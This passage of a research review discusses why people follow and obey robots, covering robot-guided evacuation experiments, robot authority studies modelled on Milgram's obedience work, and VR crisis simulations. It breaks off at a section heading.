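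Nobody seems to have published such a test. Washburn and colleagues came fairly close in their library study, although their participants had agreed to try out a robot's navigation. The robot led them to an emergency exit with a sign warning that an alarm would sound, and in some trials it nudged the door. All three people who saw this thought the robot was malfunctioning, and none opened the door. Washburn and colleagues conclude that the fault deterred people from trusting the robot. But nobody opened the door when the robot simply waited there either, so the fault could not have reduced compliance. The fault also occurred while people were deciding whether to open the door, rather than beforehand.

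In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) observed people who came back to a robot after seeing it fail. Their robot arm made coffee in a university hallway for about three weeks, with no experimenter present while people used it, and sometimes forgot the cup or the coffee capsule. Customers had consented to being recorded, and the researchers studied their reactions rather than their compliance. Customers visibly reacted to 42 of 43 errors. A field test could therefore use video to check whether people had noticed a failure. Asking them about it would prompt them to form an opinion before the robot's next request.

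Seven of the 49 customers returned, one of them seven times. Without a comparison group, we cannot tell how many stayed away because of the errors. But three of those who returned reacted when the robot got something right that it had previously got wrong. One said, "oh it worked this time". These three had ordered another coffee even though they remembered the failure and half expected it to happen again.

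## Robots given the role of an authority

The robots at the dormitory doors and the coffee machine had no authority over people, but the Georgia Tech researchers suspected that people followed the robot in the smoke experiment because they saw it as an authority figure. Other researchers have tested this kind of influence directly by putting a robot in charge of people and having it tell them to keep doing something they want to stop.

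Studies that give a robot the role of an authority take their method from Milgram's obedience studies, which he ran in 1961 and 1962, mostly at Yale University. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person electric shocks of up to 450 volts for mistakes in a memory test. The other person was an actor and the shocks were fake. If a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter used a series of set prompts, each firmer than the last. In the baseline version, 25 of 40 volunteers went all the way to 450 volts (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014, *Meta-Milgram*).

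### A coach that kept asking for more practice

In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) replaced the shocks with a tedious task and the experimenter with a coach. Participants searched blurry radar images for hostile vehicles. The researchers told them to practise until they felt ready, then take a test with a pass mark of 850 points. An experimenter introduced the coach, which called itself Alex, and left the room. After each image, the coach announced how many targets the participant had found.

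After every 25 images, participants saw an invented score just above the pass mark. They could press a button at any time to try to move on to the test, which did not exist. The first four times they tried, the coach asked them to keep practising. It began with "Please continue with practice" and ended by saying that their performance was sufficient but that more practice was "absolutely essential". The fifth attempt ended the session. Haring and colleagues measured compliance as the time between a person's first and fifth attempts to move on.

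In the first study, each of 60 civilians at an American university had one of three coaches: a woman, a small humanoid robot called Nao, or a Roomba vacuum cleaner disguised with a printed shell and a camera. Half had the coach in the room and half saw the coach over live video. In the second study, each of 91 US Air Force cadets was in a room with one of these coaches or with Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall. The human-likeness scores below come from a database that rates robots from 0 to 100 by their physical features.

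| Coach | Human-likeness | Extra practice, civilians | Extra practice, cadets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 21.5 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Nao | 46 | 9.6 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Disguised Roomba | 0.4 | 9.8 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Baxter | 27 | – | 7.8 minutes |

People kept going two to three times as long for a human as for a robot. They looked at another 21 to 30 images on average after each of the human's requests, compared with 7 to 11 after each of a robot's. They worked about as accurately for the robots as for the human, so they were still making an effort. The cadets, whose training stresses following orders, kept going for the robots about as long as the civilians did.

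Each study used one woman as its human coach (in the civilian study, one of the paper's authors), so the comparison with humans rests on two people. But the gap between the human and robot coaches is large, and the civilian study may understate it. Haring and colleagues excluded seven civilians who had not finished within the hour, and people who kept practising whenever the coach asked were the most likely to run out of time. If most of the seven had the human coach, the true gap was wider.

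The robots' ten minutes are harder to interpret. No group received the same requests as plain text on the screen, so the robots may have added nothing to the effect of the words. Carrying on was also fairly sensible, because the invented scores were only just above the pass mark and a coach might know how hard the test was. Someone who reasoned this way was taking advice from a machine that seemed better informed, and measuring only time can't distinguish that from obedience.

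Civilians practised slightly longer for a coach in the room (15.6 extra minutes) than for one on video (11.7), counting the human and the robots together. The difference was borderline significant (p = 0.054, or 0.047 after adjusting for how long people had practised before first trying to stop). Human-likeness made no detectable difference among the robots. The disguised vacuum cleaner got at least as much extra practice out of people as the Nao did, and Baxter, which Haring and colleagues had expected to be more imposing, got the least.

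### Other robots in charge

*Placing robots in positions of authority* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports an earlier experiment at the University of Manitoba in which people also obeyed a robot less than a human. Two of the researchers give the details in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). Participants renamed computer files by hand for up to 80 minutes, supposedly to supply data for a machine-learning system. They had heard twice, and read once, that they could leave whenever they liked. If they tried to leave, the experimenter gave them up to four prompts, starting with a polite request and ending with "The experiment requires that you continue."

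When the experimenter was an actor in a lab coat, 86% of people stayed to the end, compared with 46% when it was a Nao, a robot 58 cm tall with a childlike voice. People argued with the robot and offered it compromises, but many carried on renaming files anyway.

Some participants may have been obeying the people behind the robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* reports that the researchers had said they were helping the engineering department test it. The article also quotes their suggestion that participants may have shifted the authority role from the robot to a person. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) extended the work to robots with different bodies. About half of the participants kept going, and neither the robot's body nor its apparent autonomy had a detectable effect.

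Geiskkovitch and colleagues suggest that obedience may depend more on how much authority people think the robot has. That is plausible, but a correlation between the two could also arise because obeying the robot leads people to see it as an authority. Someone who has just spent 80 minutes renaming files on a robot's instructions has a motive to justify it by deciding that the robot had some authority.

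*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) found that people obeyed a robot as often as a professor. In a shortened version of Milgram's procedure, a professor told 20 people to give shocks and a robot told another 20. Science in Poland reports that two people in each group withdrew, so 18 of 20 obeyed in both. This is close to a ceiling effect. The number obeying the robot would have had to fall to 11 before the difference became statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.03).

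In another study reported by the same Polish university, SWPS University, 75% of people doing assigned tasks under supervision obeyed a human and 63% obeyed a humanoid robot. People also worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot. Robots can therefore get people to do things they would rather not do, but people usually obey them less than they obey a human in the same role.

All 26 people in the smoke experiment followed the robot, even though it had less obvious authority than the one in Manitoba. The Manitoba robot had to keep people at a dull task that they wanted to stop. The people in the smoke wanted to get out, and the robot pointed to a way out when nobody had said they wanted to use the front door. A robot needs much less authority to guide people who are undecided than to overrule a decision they have made, so the 46% in Manitoba isn't an upper limit on how many people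 would follow a robot in a hallway.

### Giving a robot more authority

Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, found that a robot with more authority had less influence. One would expect the opposite if people followed the robot in the smoke because of its authority. In the study, a humanoid robot called Pepper suggested answers to people doing difficult memory and attention tasks. People gave an answer, heard Pepper's suggestion and then gave a final answer, and the researchers measured how far they moved towards the suggestion.

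According to the University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures*, Pepper was the researcher for some of the 32 participants, who dealt with nobody else. For the others, Saunderson was the researcher and Pepper was there to help. In Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, Saunderson said the helper was about 60% persuasive, while the robot in charge was about 25% persuasive with men and 45% with women. Only 16 people met each version of the robot, so the difference between men and women is based on very few people.

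Saunderson suggests that people did not accept the robot as a legitimate authority, or that some felt it threatened their independence. Participants may also have trusted the helper's suggestions more because a human researcher who knew the answers had told them it was there to help, while nobody had vouched for the robot in charge. If so, the experiment shows that a human's endorsement makes a robot more persuasive as much as it shows that authority makes one less persuasive.

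The evacuation robot doesn't clearly fit the role of either authority or helper. On the way to the conference room, it was a guide provided by the researchers, much like Pepper in the helper role. In the smoke, it stood with its sign lit and no human in view.

Saunderson and Nejat also gave the robot control over money. The robot was more persuasive when it offered rewards for correct answers than when it threatened penalties for wrong ones. They took this to mean that people treated the robot's suggestions as less risky than their own estimates. But according to the University of Toronto, the rewards always came first, so people may have grown less willing to listen over time.

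McClurg (2025), in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, calls the results on robot authority mixed. In an experiment by Sembroski and colleagues, people were more likely to comply with a robot they thought had more authority than the experimenter. Hou and colleagues teamed participants with a human and a robot, and found that whichever of the two had authority influenced participants more. But Jois and Wagner found that people may not accept a robot's authority to punish them.

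In an experiment in Sydney, a large two-armed robot acted as a security guard on two Sunday afternoons. It stood in front of an exit from a public building and told people to use another exit 30 metres away. The people did not know they were in an experiment. Chang, Rea and colleagues cite the experiment in *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* as an example of harsh authority cues, because the robot had a low, dominating voice and opened its arms to block people's path.

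Moving its arms doesn't seem to have made people more likely to obey the robot. In one version, the robot kept its arms still and held a sign saying that the exit was closed, and 29 of 37 people (78%) obeyed. In the other, it had no sign but rose up and spread its arms if people kept coming, and 29 of 48 (60%) obeyed. People found the robot with moving arms more aggressive. The difference in obedience could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.1), and the two versions differed in both the sign and the arms, but the results give no reason to think that people obey a more forceful robot more often. The sign may also have worked by telling people something useful about the door, without making the robot seem more important.

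People may also comply less with a taller robot, although taller humans tend to get more compliance. In *A Matter of Height*, students waiting for their course credits met a robotic table that was either 95 cm or 132 cm tall. Those who met the short one agreed to answer 133 questions on average, and those who met the tall one agreed to 81 (p = 0.05). Students also reported more discomfort with the tall robot. The result is only borderline, with 22 people in each group, and it concerns height alone, because the table was asking for a favour and had no rank. Still, it agrees with Baxter's poor results among the cadets.

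People may comply more with a robot that they see as having less authority. Chang, Rea and colleagues showed 942 people online videos of a Pepper robot that behaved as if it had hidden abilities, for example by holding an open-ended conversation or by knowing what people were doing without looking at them. The researchers hoped that this would make the robot seem more authoritative. People rated its authority lower but complied with more of its requests, so the increase did not come from a belief that the robot had the right to give orders.

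### What made Milgram's experimenter effective

Milgram ran 23 versions of his experiment. Haslam and colleagues combined the 21 in which obedience meant continuing to 450 volts, and found that 323 of the 740 participants (43.6%) obeyed to the end. The rate in individual versions ranged from 1 in 40, when participants chose the shock level themselves, to 37 in 40, when they read out the questions and somebody else pressed the switch.

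Because the versions differed in several ways at once, Haslam and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effect of each feature with the others held constant. These are the features that concern the authority:

| Feature | Obeyed with it | Obeyed without it | Effect with other features held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authority tells people to raise the shocks | 49% | 12% | More obedience |
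| Its instructions are consistent | 44% | 20% | More obedience |
| The experimenter stays in the room | 46% | 33% | More obedience |
| The authority is a researcher, not a fellow participant | 44% | 38% | Somewhat less obedience |
| The setting is Yale, not a dingy office | 43% | 48% | No clear effect |

Directiveness (explicit instructions about what to do next) had the strongest effect. The result for consistency comes from a single version with 20 participants, in which two experimenters gave opposite orders and only four participants continued.

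Read cautiously, Milgram's data don't show that an authority's legitimacy matters much, although textbooks often say that people obeyed because the experimenter was a scientist at a famous university. When an apparent fellow participant took over and gave definite orders, 11 of 20 people still went to the end. When the fellow participant only suggested shock levels, four of 20 did. Haslam and colleagues think the lack of direct orders explains the lower figure better than the lack of status. They also warn that the apparent advantage of an illegitimate authority may be a statistical artefact, because the features overlap so much.

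*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) cites an experiment in which people obeyed just as much when the study was a commercial marketing test as when it was for science. It also describes evidence that people obeyed partly to avoid a confrontation. About 55% of people went to the end in the versions of Milgram's experiment where stopping meant defying the experimenter face to face, compared with about 11% in the versions where it didn't.

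Milgram's explanation was that people under an authority stop feeling fully responsible for what they do, which is close to a responsibility shift. His data support this only weakly. When he asked participants afterwards to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering, those who had obeyed fully gave the experimenter only slightly more of it than they gave themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski point out that participants may have felt differently while giving the shocks, before they had time to reflect on what they had done.

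### Whether a sign and two arms are enough

The robot in the smoke was certainly directive, since its arms pointed towards one exit while the alarm gave no directions. It was also consistent, since it kept pointing the same way and no second robot or warden contradicted it. The exit sign over the front door did contradict it, but few participants noticed the sign. The robot also stood right outside the room.

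The words "Emergency Guide Robot" gave the robot a claim to legitimacy, but legitimacy is the feature of authority with the least support in Milgram's data. If the robot's authority resembled that of Milgram's experimenter, its pointing arms probably mattered more than its title. But a lit arrow would be just as directive, and few people would call an arrow an authority. People in an evacuation may follow directions just because they don't have an answer of their own.

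People in the smoke could leave by the front door without arguing with the robot. The need to argue seems to have kept Milgram's volunteers in their seats, and in Manitoba and the coaching studies, people who wanted to stop had to face a robot that asked them to continue, sometimes several times. Walking away from a robot that only waves its arms is socially much easier, so fear of confrontation can explain little of what people did in the smoke.

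Whether a robot should lose authority after a visible mistake depends on where the authority comes from. Someone who obeys a fire warden because wardens know the building has a reason to stop after seeing the warden take a wrong turn, but someone who obeys because of the warden's position has no particular reason to. Only authority based on position would explain why the robot's detour made no difference. The timing may also have helped the robot keep its authority, because its sign was apparently unlit until the emergency, so participants saw it fail before it had visibly taken up its official role.

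Milgram's studies don't show whether people are less likely to obey an authority who has already made a mistake, because the experimenter had not made one beforehand in any of the 21 versions. Haring and colleagues suspect that poor performance somewhat reduced their robots' authority. Several participants complained that the coach's feedback had not helped them learn the task. The human coach gave the same feedback, and Haring and colleagues suggest that ordinary social norms protected her from losing authority. This is a guess, since no group had a coach that gave better feedback.

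The Manitoba experiment offers some evidence in the other direction. According to the World Economic Forum article, some participants said afterwards that the robot might have been broken, yet they had carried on renaming files for it. They seem similar to the people who followed the lost robot through the smoke, but they had not watched the robot fail. They seem to have inferred a malfunction from its strange insistence on more data, and the article doesn't report how many of the people who quit suspected the same thing.

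None of these experiments compared an official-looking robot with a plain one after both had failed. The maze simulations came closest, though unintentionally. After a failure, 31 of 60 people went back to the robot with emergency signs and waving arms, and 42 of 60 went back to the plain TurtleBot. The authority explanation predicts the opposite, but the plain robot appeared in the version where only a $1 bonus was at stake, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the signs.

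The office simulation would be a better place to test this. Only 24% of people there followed the robot after its detour, which leaves plenty of room for an official sign to raise the figure. If the sign raised it to 45%, researchers would need about 80 people with each kind of robot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need comparison groups whose robot had worked properly.

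## Later evacuations with groups, crowds and explanations

Seven years after the smoke experiment, Wagner's research group, by then at Pennsylvania State University (Penn State), published results from a larger set of evacuations in a real building. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) report that 112 people took part, some alone and some in groups. When a smoke alarm went off without warning, 95.28% of participants followed a robot towards an exit they did not know.

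### A surprise alarm on an office floor

*Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), by the same researchers, describes the procedure for 14 people who took part alone. They received $50 for what they thought was a study about interacting with a robot and reading a paper. An experimenter brought them to an office floor, introduced a four-wheeled robot with two arms, told them it would guide them to their task, and left. An operator remotely steered the robot, which led each person to a cubicle and stayed in the room.

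Four minutes later, an experimenter set off the smoke alarms. The robot turned to face the door, gestured towards it and led the way to the farther of two exits. The other was the door people had come in by. Both had exit signs, and there was no smoke in the way of either.

The group tested two kinds of guidance, which Nayyar and Wagner call shepherding and handoff in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023). A shepherding robot leads people all the way to the exit. In a handoff system, three robots stand along the route, and each points to the next robot or to the exit. People evacuated faster with several robots, although they waited about as long before setting off.

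The robots almost certainly had not failed before the evacuation. The procedure includes no staged mistake on the way to the cubicle. Nayyar and Wagner list the variations they planned to add, such as a robot that changes direction during the evacuation or leads people through a closed door, and none involves an earlier failure. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* also said that the first physical tests would leave out robot mistakes. The 95% therefore probably reflects how often people follow a robot that has done nothing wrong.

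That makes these evacuations the closest thing to a baseline for the smoke experiment. If each of the 26 people in the smoke had been as likely to follow the robot as the people at Penn State, the chance of all 26 following it would have been a bit more than a quarter. So people whose robot had got lost behaved much like people whose robot had not, and a following rate close to 100% is normal for this kind of experiment.

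The Penn State result also shows that people will follow a robot away from a familiar exit when no smoke blocks it. The 14 people who took part alone were aged 20 to 65, so the behaviour isn't limited to students. But, as in the smoke experiment, they may have been deferring to the experimenter.

The percentage matches 101 out of 106 people and can't be a share of 112, which suggests that the researchers left out six people and that five refused. Two of the 14 people who were alone with a shepherding robot did not follow it, which would leave three refusals among the other 92. People on their own may have been a little more willing to refuse, but a split this uneven could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.13). The 92 also include people who were alone with handoff robots, and people who walk out as a group don't decide separately.

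### A crowd running the other way

Most people in a burning building are not alone, and a crowd can itself be dangerous. Wagner, Zhu and Lin, in *Interactive and collaborative robot-assisted emergency evacuations*, cite the 2003 Station nightclub fire, in which 100 people died, to show what can happen at choke points. A useful robot would sometimes have to send people away from the exit that everyone else is using.

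In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner used a simulation with 480 online participants to test whether people would go where a robot directed them. The robot first guided each participant to a meeting room, either directly or by way of a figure of eight around an office. Participants then answered a question about how well it had guided them. When the emergency began, they had 40 seconds to get out. The robot directed them to the right, and in half of the conditions a crowd of animated people ran to the left. Both exits were out of sight and equally far away.

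| Robot | Followed it with no crowd | Followed it when a crowd ran the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Shepherding, no mistake | 75% | 45% |
| Shepherding, after a detour | 60% | 12% |
| Handoff, no mistake | 27% | 2% |
| Handoff, after a detour | 19% | 3% |

Each figure comes from 59 or 60 people. Nayyar and Wagner later summarised the result as most people following the crowd. Most did with the handoff robots (87% to 90%) and with the shepherding robot that had taken a detour (78%). When the shepherding robot had made no mistake, people split about evenly between following it and following the crowd.

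This simulation varied the robot's failure and the situation independently, which few studies of failed robots have done. The detour reduced following of the shepherding robot by 15 percentage points without a crowd, which could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08), and by 33 points with a crowd, which is far more than chance would produce. The detour seems to have had a larger effect with a crowd, although the two effects differ by only about 1.6 standard errors.

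A crowd could make a robot's earlier failure matter more in two ways. It shows people another way out, so someone who had been paying attention only to the robot now has to choose. It is also evidence about where the exit is, since people running somewhere may know the way. The first possibility supports the idea that people in the smoke never compared the robot with the front door. Researchers could separate the two by replacing the crowd with a flashing light over the other exit, which would attract attention without suggesting that anyone had chosen to go there.

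The figures also show how much the effect of a failure depends on how many people would have followed anyway. Hardly anyone followed the handoff robots when there was a crowd, so a detour could not make things much worse. At the other extreme, nearly everyone followed the robots at Penn State. In the simulation without a crowd, the detour halved the odds of following the shepherding robot, from 3 to 1 down to 1.5 to 1. If a detour also halved the odds at Penn State, they would fall from about 19 to 1 to 9.5 to 1, and the share of people following from 95% to

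9.5 / (9.5 + 1) ≈ 90%

Researchers would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, and the smoke experiment had 13. This calculation assumes that a failure has the same effect on the odds in a building as on a screen, which nobody has checked.

Handoff robots show how poorly a simulation can predict behaviour in a building. In simulation, only 27% of people followed them, even when there was no crowd and the robot made no mistake. At Penn State, five people refused to follow a robot, and at most three of them could have been with handoff robots. Unless very few people met those robots, a far larger share followed them in the building than in simulation.

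### Giving people a reason to follow

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, used the same simulation to test whether a message from the robot could persuade people to follow it instead of the crowd. All the participants had seen the shepherding robot take its detour. During the emergency, the robot displayed an invitation to follow it, either alone or with one of three reasons. The group with no message came from the earlier experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign people between that group and the groups that saw a message.

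| Message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 7 of 59 (12%) |
| Invitation with no reason | 13 of 59 (22%) |
| "because I am a robot" | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 26 of 59 (44%) |

An explanation that says only that the robot is a robot gives people no reason to follow it. Nayyar and colleagues borrowed this kind of empty explanation from a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues, which found that people complied more with a request when it came with something that merely sounded like a reason. The data don't establish the claim in Nayyar and colleagues' abstract that explanations increase following even when they are uninformative. Neither the bare invitation nor the empty reason led to significantly more following than no message, and the difference was still just short of significant when the two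 groups were combined (p ≈ 0.08).

On a screen, the message about the exit clearly worked, and it did better than the two uninformative messages combined (p ≈ 0.006). Nayyar and colleagues suspect that uninformative messages would be more effective on people under the stress of a real evacuation.

"Informative" here means only that the message claimed something relevant. The two exits were equally far away and participants couldn't see either of them, so they couldn't check the claim, which came from a robot that had just led them in a figure of eight. With the message, this robot attracted 44% of people, about as many as an error-free robot with no message (45%). The message "This exit is closer" had a similar effect in the office simulation, but here it had that effect even though a crowd was going the other way.

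In a follow-up with 116 people, a more detailed message did not make people more likely to follow the robot. The message explained that the robot knew where the emergency was, had learned all the exits and could use its camera to find an unblocked one. Of those who saw it, 39% followed the robot, compared with 42% of those who saw only the short claim about the closest exit. The long message also added about seven seconds to the evacuation. If people had been weighing what the robot knew, the details should have made some difference.

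The experiment also comes close to testing whether an official title helps a robot that has failed. Calling itself an "emergency robot" instead of a "robot" raised the share of people who followed it by about 7 percentage points. With 60 people in each group, the true effect could be anything from a drop of 9 points to a rise of 23. The title may have some influence, but these results give little reason to think it explains most of people's behavior.

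People's accounts did not reliably match where they went. Across the four messages, 47% said they had chosen to use the robot's guidance after the emergency began, but only 31% ended up in the corridor to its exit. Some may have started following the robot and then changed their minds. Only 38% believed that it would find an exit quickly.

### Bystanders who do nothing

These simulations can't test diffusion of responsibility, because joining a crowd also lets people share the blame if things go wrong, perhaps more easily than following a robot does. In the classic research on diffusion, the bystanders stayed where they were.

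In an experiment that Latané and Darley published in 1968, students filled in questionnaires while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of 24 students who were alone, 18 (75%) went to report it. When two actors sat in the room and ignored the smoke, only one student in ten did. The researchers also put three real participants together, and in only three of eight groups did anybody report the smoke. If each person had acted independently, with a 75% chance of reporting it, at least one member of a group of three would have done so

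1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

of the time. Later research has found the same pattern in many settings. *Prosocial priming and bystander effect in an online context* summarises several decades of it as showing that people become less likely to help as the number of bystanders rises.

Diffusion of responsibility is one explanation for why company kept people in their seats in the smoke-filled room. Latané and Darley gave more weight to another, that each person saw the others sitting calmly and concluded that the smoke was harmless. In a robot-guided evacuation, people who stay seated are not following the robot, so passive bystanders could reduce compliance instead of raising it. Diffusion predicts more compliance only among people who have already decided to leave.

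People in groups at Penn State showed little sign of holding one another back. Nayyar and colleagues found no difference in how long people waited before evacuating across conditions, which included both individuals and groups. An alarm and a gesturing robot may be less ambiguous than smoke from a vent.

At Penn State, 12 people followed a robot while alone, which adds to the evidence from the smoke experiment that compliance doesn't depend on bystanders. But they had not seen the robot fail, so their behavior doesn't show whether people need company to overlook a failure. Groups at the Harvard dormitories let the plain robot in more often than individuals did, but compliance at Penn State was so high that company could hardly have raised it.

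One of the variations that Nayyar and Wagner planned, in which actors would ignore the robot's directions, would be more informative. If the actors stayed at their desks, the experiment would be close to Latané and Darley's, with a robot added. Half of the participants would also have to see the robot get lost beforehand, to show whether being with other people affects how they respond to a failure.

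### Handing responsibility to the robot

Responsibility can shift even when no bystanders are present. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that such a shift could explain why people trusted a faulty robot more in the smoke than in simulations, but they raise the idea while reviewing earlier research, and their own experiment didn't test it.

In that experiment, 110 people imagined leaving their cat at home with a feeding robot while they went on a 28-day safari. Each day they chose between a trip into the jungle, with pictures and interesting facts, and a dull drive to a village to check on the feeding. The cat could survive two and a half days without food. The robot worked until the fourth week, when it failed on three consecutive days. By the end, 58% of the participants' cats had died.

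Half of the participants in the experiment began by watching a video in which the robot prepared the food badly. They rated their trust in it at 3.5 out of 10, compared with 6.5 among people who had watched it succeed. After a week in which the robot fed the cat every day, the ratings had risen to 6.8 and 7.6. The video had no significant effect on how often people checked on the robot, or on how many cats died.

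People in the feeding study seem to have disregarded the failure, and they had good reason to. It was a single event in a video, and the successes that followed soon outnumbered it. The study suggests that good experience can outweigh an early failure, but it doesn't explain why people would overlook a failure they saw only a few minutes earlier.

The study also does not test whether people shifted responsibility to the robot. Ullrich and colleagues measured trust, checks on the robot and cat deaths, but did not ask who was responsible for the cat. Every participant had a robot, so there was no comparison group with, say, a mechanical dispenser. People checked less often over time, from 3.2 times in the first week to 2.3 in the third. They may have been handing responsibility to the robot, but growing confidence in it would produce the same pattern.

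Shifting responsibility to the robot would not obviously make people overlook its failure. People who follow an official-looking robot into trouble can say that it was in charge, but this excuse is weaker if they have just watched it get lost, because others will ask why they followed it again. People who care about blame should therefore be more reluctant to follow a robot after seeing it fail. The shift could explain the smoke experiment only if people felt relieved of the decision before they thought about how following the robot would look to others.

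### Measuring control and responsibility

Psychologists can measure how a machine affects people's *sense of agency*, the feeling of being in control of one's actions and their consequences. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020) had 30 people play a game with Cozmo, a small robot. A balloon on a screen inflated towards a pin. Players lost points if they stopped it by tapping a cube, but they lost the most if it burst. Cozmo was in sleep mode in some rounds. In the others, it could also stop the balloon, and the player lost no points if it did.

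After each round, players rated how much control they felt over the outcome. When they stopped the balloon themselves, they felt less in control if Cozmo could also have stopped it than if they were playing alone. A human partner reduced their sense of control about as much as the robot did, but an air pump that could affect the balloon in the same way did not reduce it. So a robot can take the place of another person in this respect, much as Ullrich and colleagues suggest.

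However, Cozmo never told players what to do. They made their own decisions beside a robot that might have acted, whereas evacuees follow the robot's directions. Ciardo and colleagues think the effect arises because keeping track of what a partner might do interferes with planning one's own action, which makes the action feel less like one's own. This explanation does not involve blame, so people could feel less control and still accept full responsibility for the outcome.

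In another experiment, reported in *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions*, 28 people shared a reaction-time task with a human, a humanoid robot or a bare motor, and their sense of agency fell sharply when they worked with the motor. The researchers inferred agency from people's estimates of the delay between an action and its effect instead of asking for ratings, so the two experiments may not have measured the same thing. *When performing actions with robots* (Navare, Ciardo and colleagues, 2024) found that presenting a robot as an intentional agent affected whether people felt they were acting jointly with it.

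*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* supports the idea that people feel less responsible when an order comes from above. In its experiment, about 40 people rated their responsibility for the outcome of orders they gave or passed on. They put it at 82% when commanding a robot, 81% when commanding a human, and only 56% when passing on orders to a human. The experiment did not test people taking directions from a robot, as they would in an evacuation.

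What people say about responsibility may also differ from what they feel when they act. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) found that people have no instinctive sense of agency over the results of commands they give a computer. Yet those who commanded a robot in the other experiment said they felt largely responsible for the result. A questionnaire after an evacuation could therefore miss a brief feeling that the decision was no longer theirs.

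A responsibility shift also requires people to believe that a robot can bear responsibility, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Who is responsible?* (2025) describes one study in which people blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as a human, and another in which people assigned more responsibility to partners that seemed to have less agency. Blaming the robot does not by itself show a shift, because people can blame a robot for giving a bad direction and still blame themselves for following it.

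Ullrich and colleagues expect people to hand over responsibility most readily when the risk is high, but a small survey suggests the opposite. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), 21 people considered household tasks that a robot might do. The riskier a task seemed, the more they cared about keeping their sense of agency. They also felt they lost more agency when a third party programmed or operated the robot than when it acted autonomously. An evacuation robot belongs to a third party and works in a dangerous situation, so people like these might be reluctant to leave the decision to it. But they were imagining tasks at home with time to think, and most were young women at an American university.

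Researchers could test a responsibility shift directly by changing who is responsible before people choose an exit. In a simulation like Nayyar and Wagner's, they could tell half of the participants that the building's managers had put the robot in charge of the evacuation, and the other half that each person was responsible for choosing an exit. Each group would need some people whose robot had failed and some whose robot had not. If a responsibility shift makes people overlook failures, a failure should reduce following more among those responsible for their own choice. Researchers would have to word the instructions carefully, because telling people that the choice is theirs also reminds them that they have one, and may suggest that the researchers want them to leave the robot.

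## Robot advice in simulated shootings, drone strikes and home care

Reminding people that they can leave a robot is less of a hint if the reminder comes well before the emergency. Wagner and Colin Holbrook, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Merced, included such a reminder in a virtual-reality (VR) scenario about a shooting on a university campus. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, a 2023 paper by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes how the scenario works.

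### A tour, two wrong turns and a shooting

Participants first meet a physical robot, which tells them they will give feedback on possible new campus buildings. They then put on a headset and see a virtual copy of the same room, with the robot in the same place. They sit in a swivel chair and slide their feet to walk in the virtual space.

In the first building, the robot gives participants a short tour, reminds them that they can go anywhere, and follows them for two minutes while they explore. It tells them that they can leave at any time through any exit they can see, and asks them to lead the way out.

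In the second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors. Participants rate it on a tablet, and a few seconds later they hear gunshots and screams. A bystander dies in front of them and a window shatters. The robot then repeatedly gives bad advice. It tells participants to hide when they could escape through nearby exits, and finally tries to lead them to a distant exit near the shooter, although they have watched several bystanders get away through the closer ones. The robot has a human shape for one group and looks more like a machine for another. For a third group, it instead announces an emergency and powers down.

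The tour should make participants less likely to follow the robot just because they think the study requires it, since they have already wandered off and chosen their own exit. It can't remove that pressure entirely, because the robot gave them permission to roam while nothing was wrong, and the research assistants had mentioned life-threatening emergencies when asking for consent. A participant who hears gunfire may well guess that this is what the study is about, and that the researchers want to see what happens with the robot.

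The nearby exits help test the idea that people fix their attention on the robot and never consider an alternative. The fleeing bystanders draw attention to these exits just when participants have to decide, whereas nobody in the smoke experiment pointed out the front door. The headset also tracks where people look. If someone looks straight at a nearby exit and then follows the robot past it, they can't have done so because they failed to see the exit.

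Testing people with the robot powered down shows what they do without its advice, a comparison the smoke experiment lacked. This matters especially in a simulated shooting because the room has a large whiteboard to hide behind, and many people would hide without being told to. If, for example, 40% stayed in the room with the robot off and 55% stayed when it told them to, the robot would account for only 15 percentage points.

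Participants rate how likeable, intelligent and alive the robot seems before and after its navigation errors. The researchers can then measure how far the errors lowered people's opinion of it before events in the emergency can affect the ratings. Giving the ratings may also change what people do next, as answering questions about the robot's guidance may have done in the office simulation.

Every participant sees the robot make both wrong turns. The experiment can show that people follow a robot that has failed, but without a group whose robot makes no errors, it can't show whether the errors made them less likely to do so. The researchers could partly address this by checking whether the people whose opinion of the robot fell most were the least likely to follow it.

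The scenario also combines earlier failures with failures during the emergency, since a robot that leads people towards a gunman is failing at that moment. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* describes a version in which the robot makes another navigation error during the attack. A participant who stops following the robot at that point could be reacting to any of these failures.

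### What the researchers have reported

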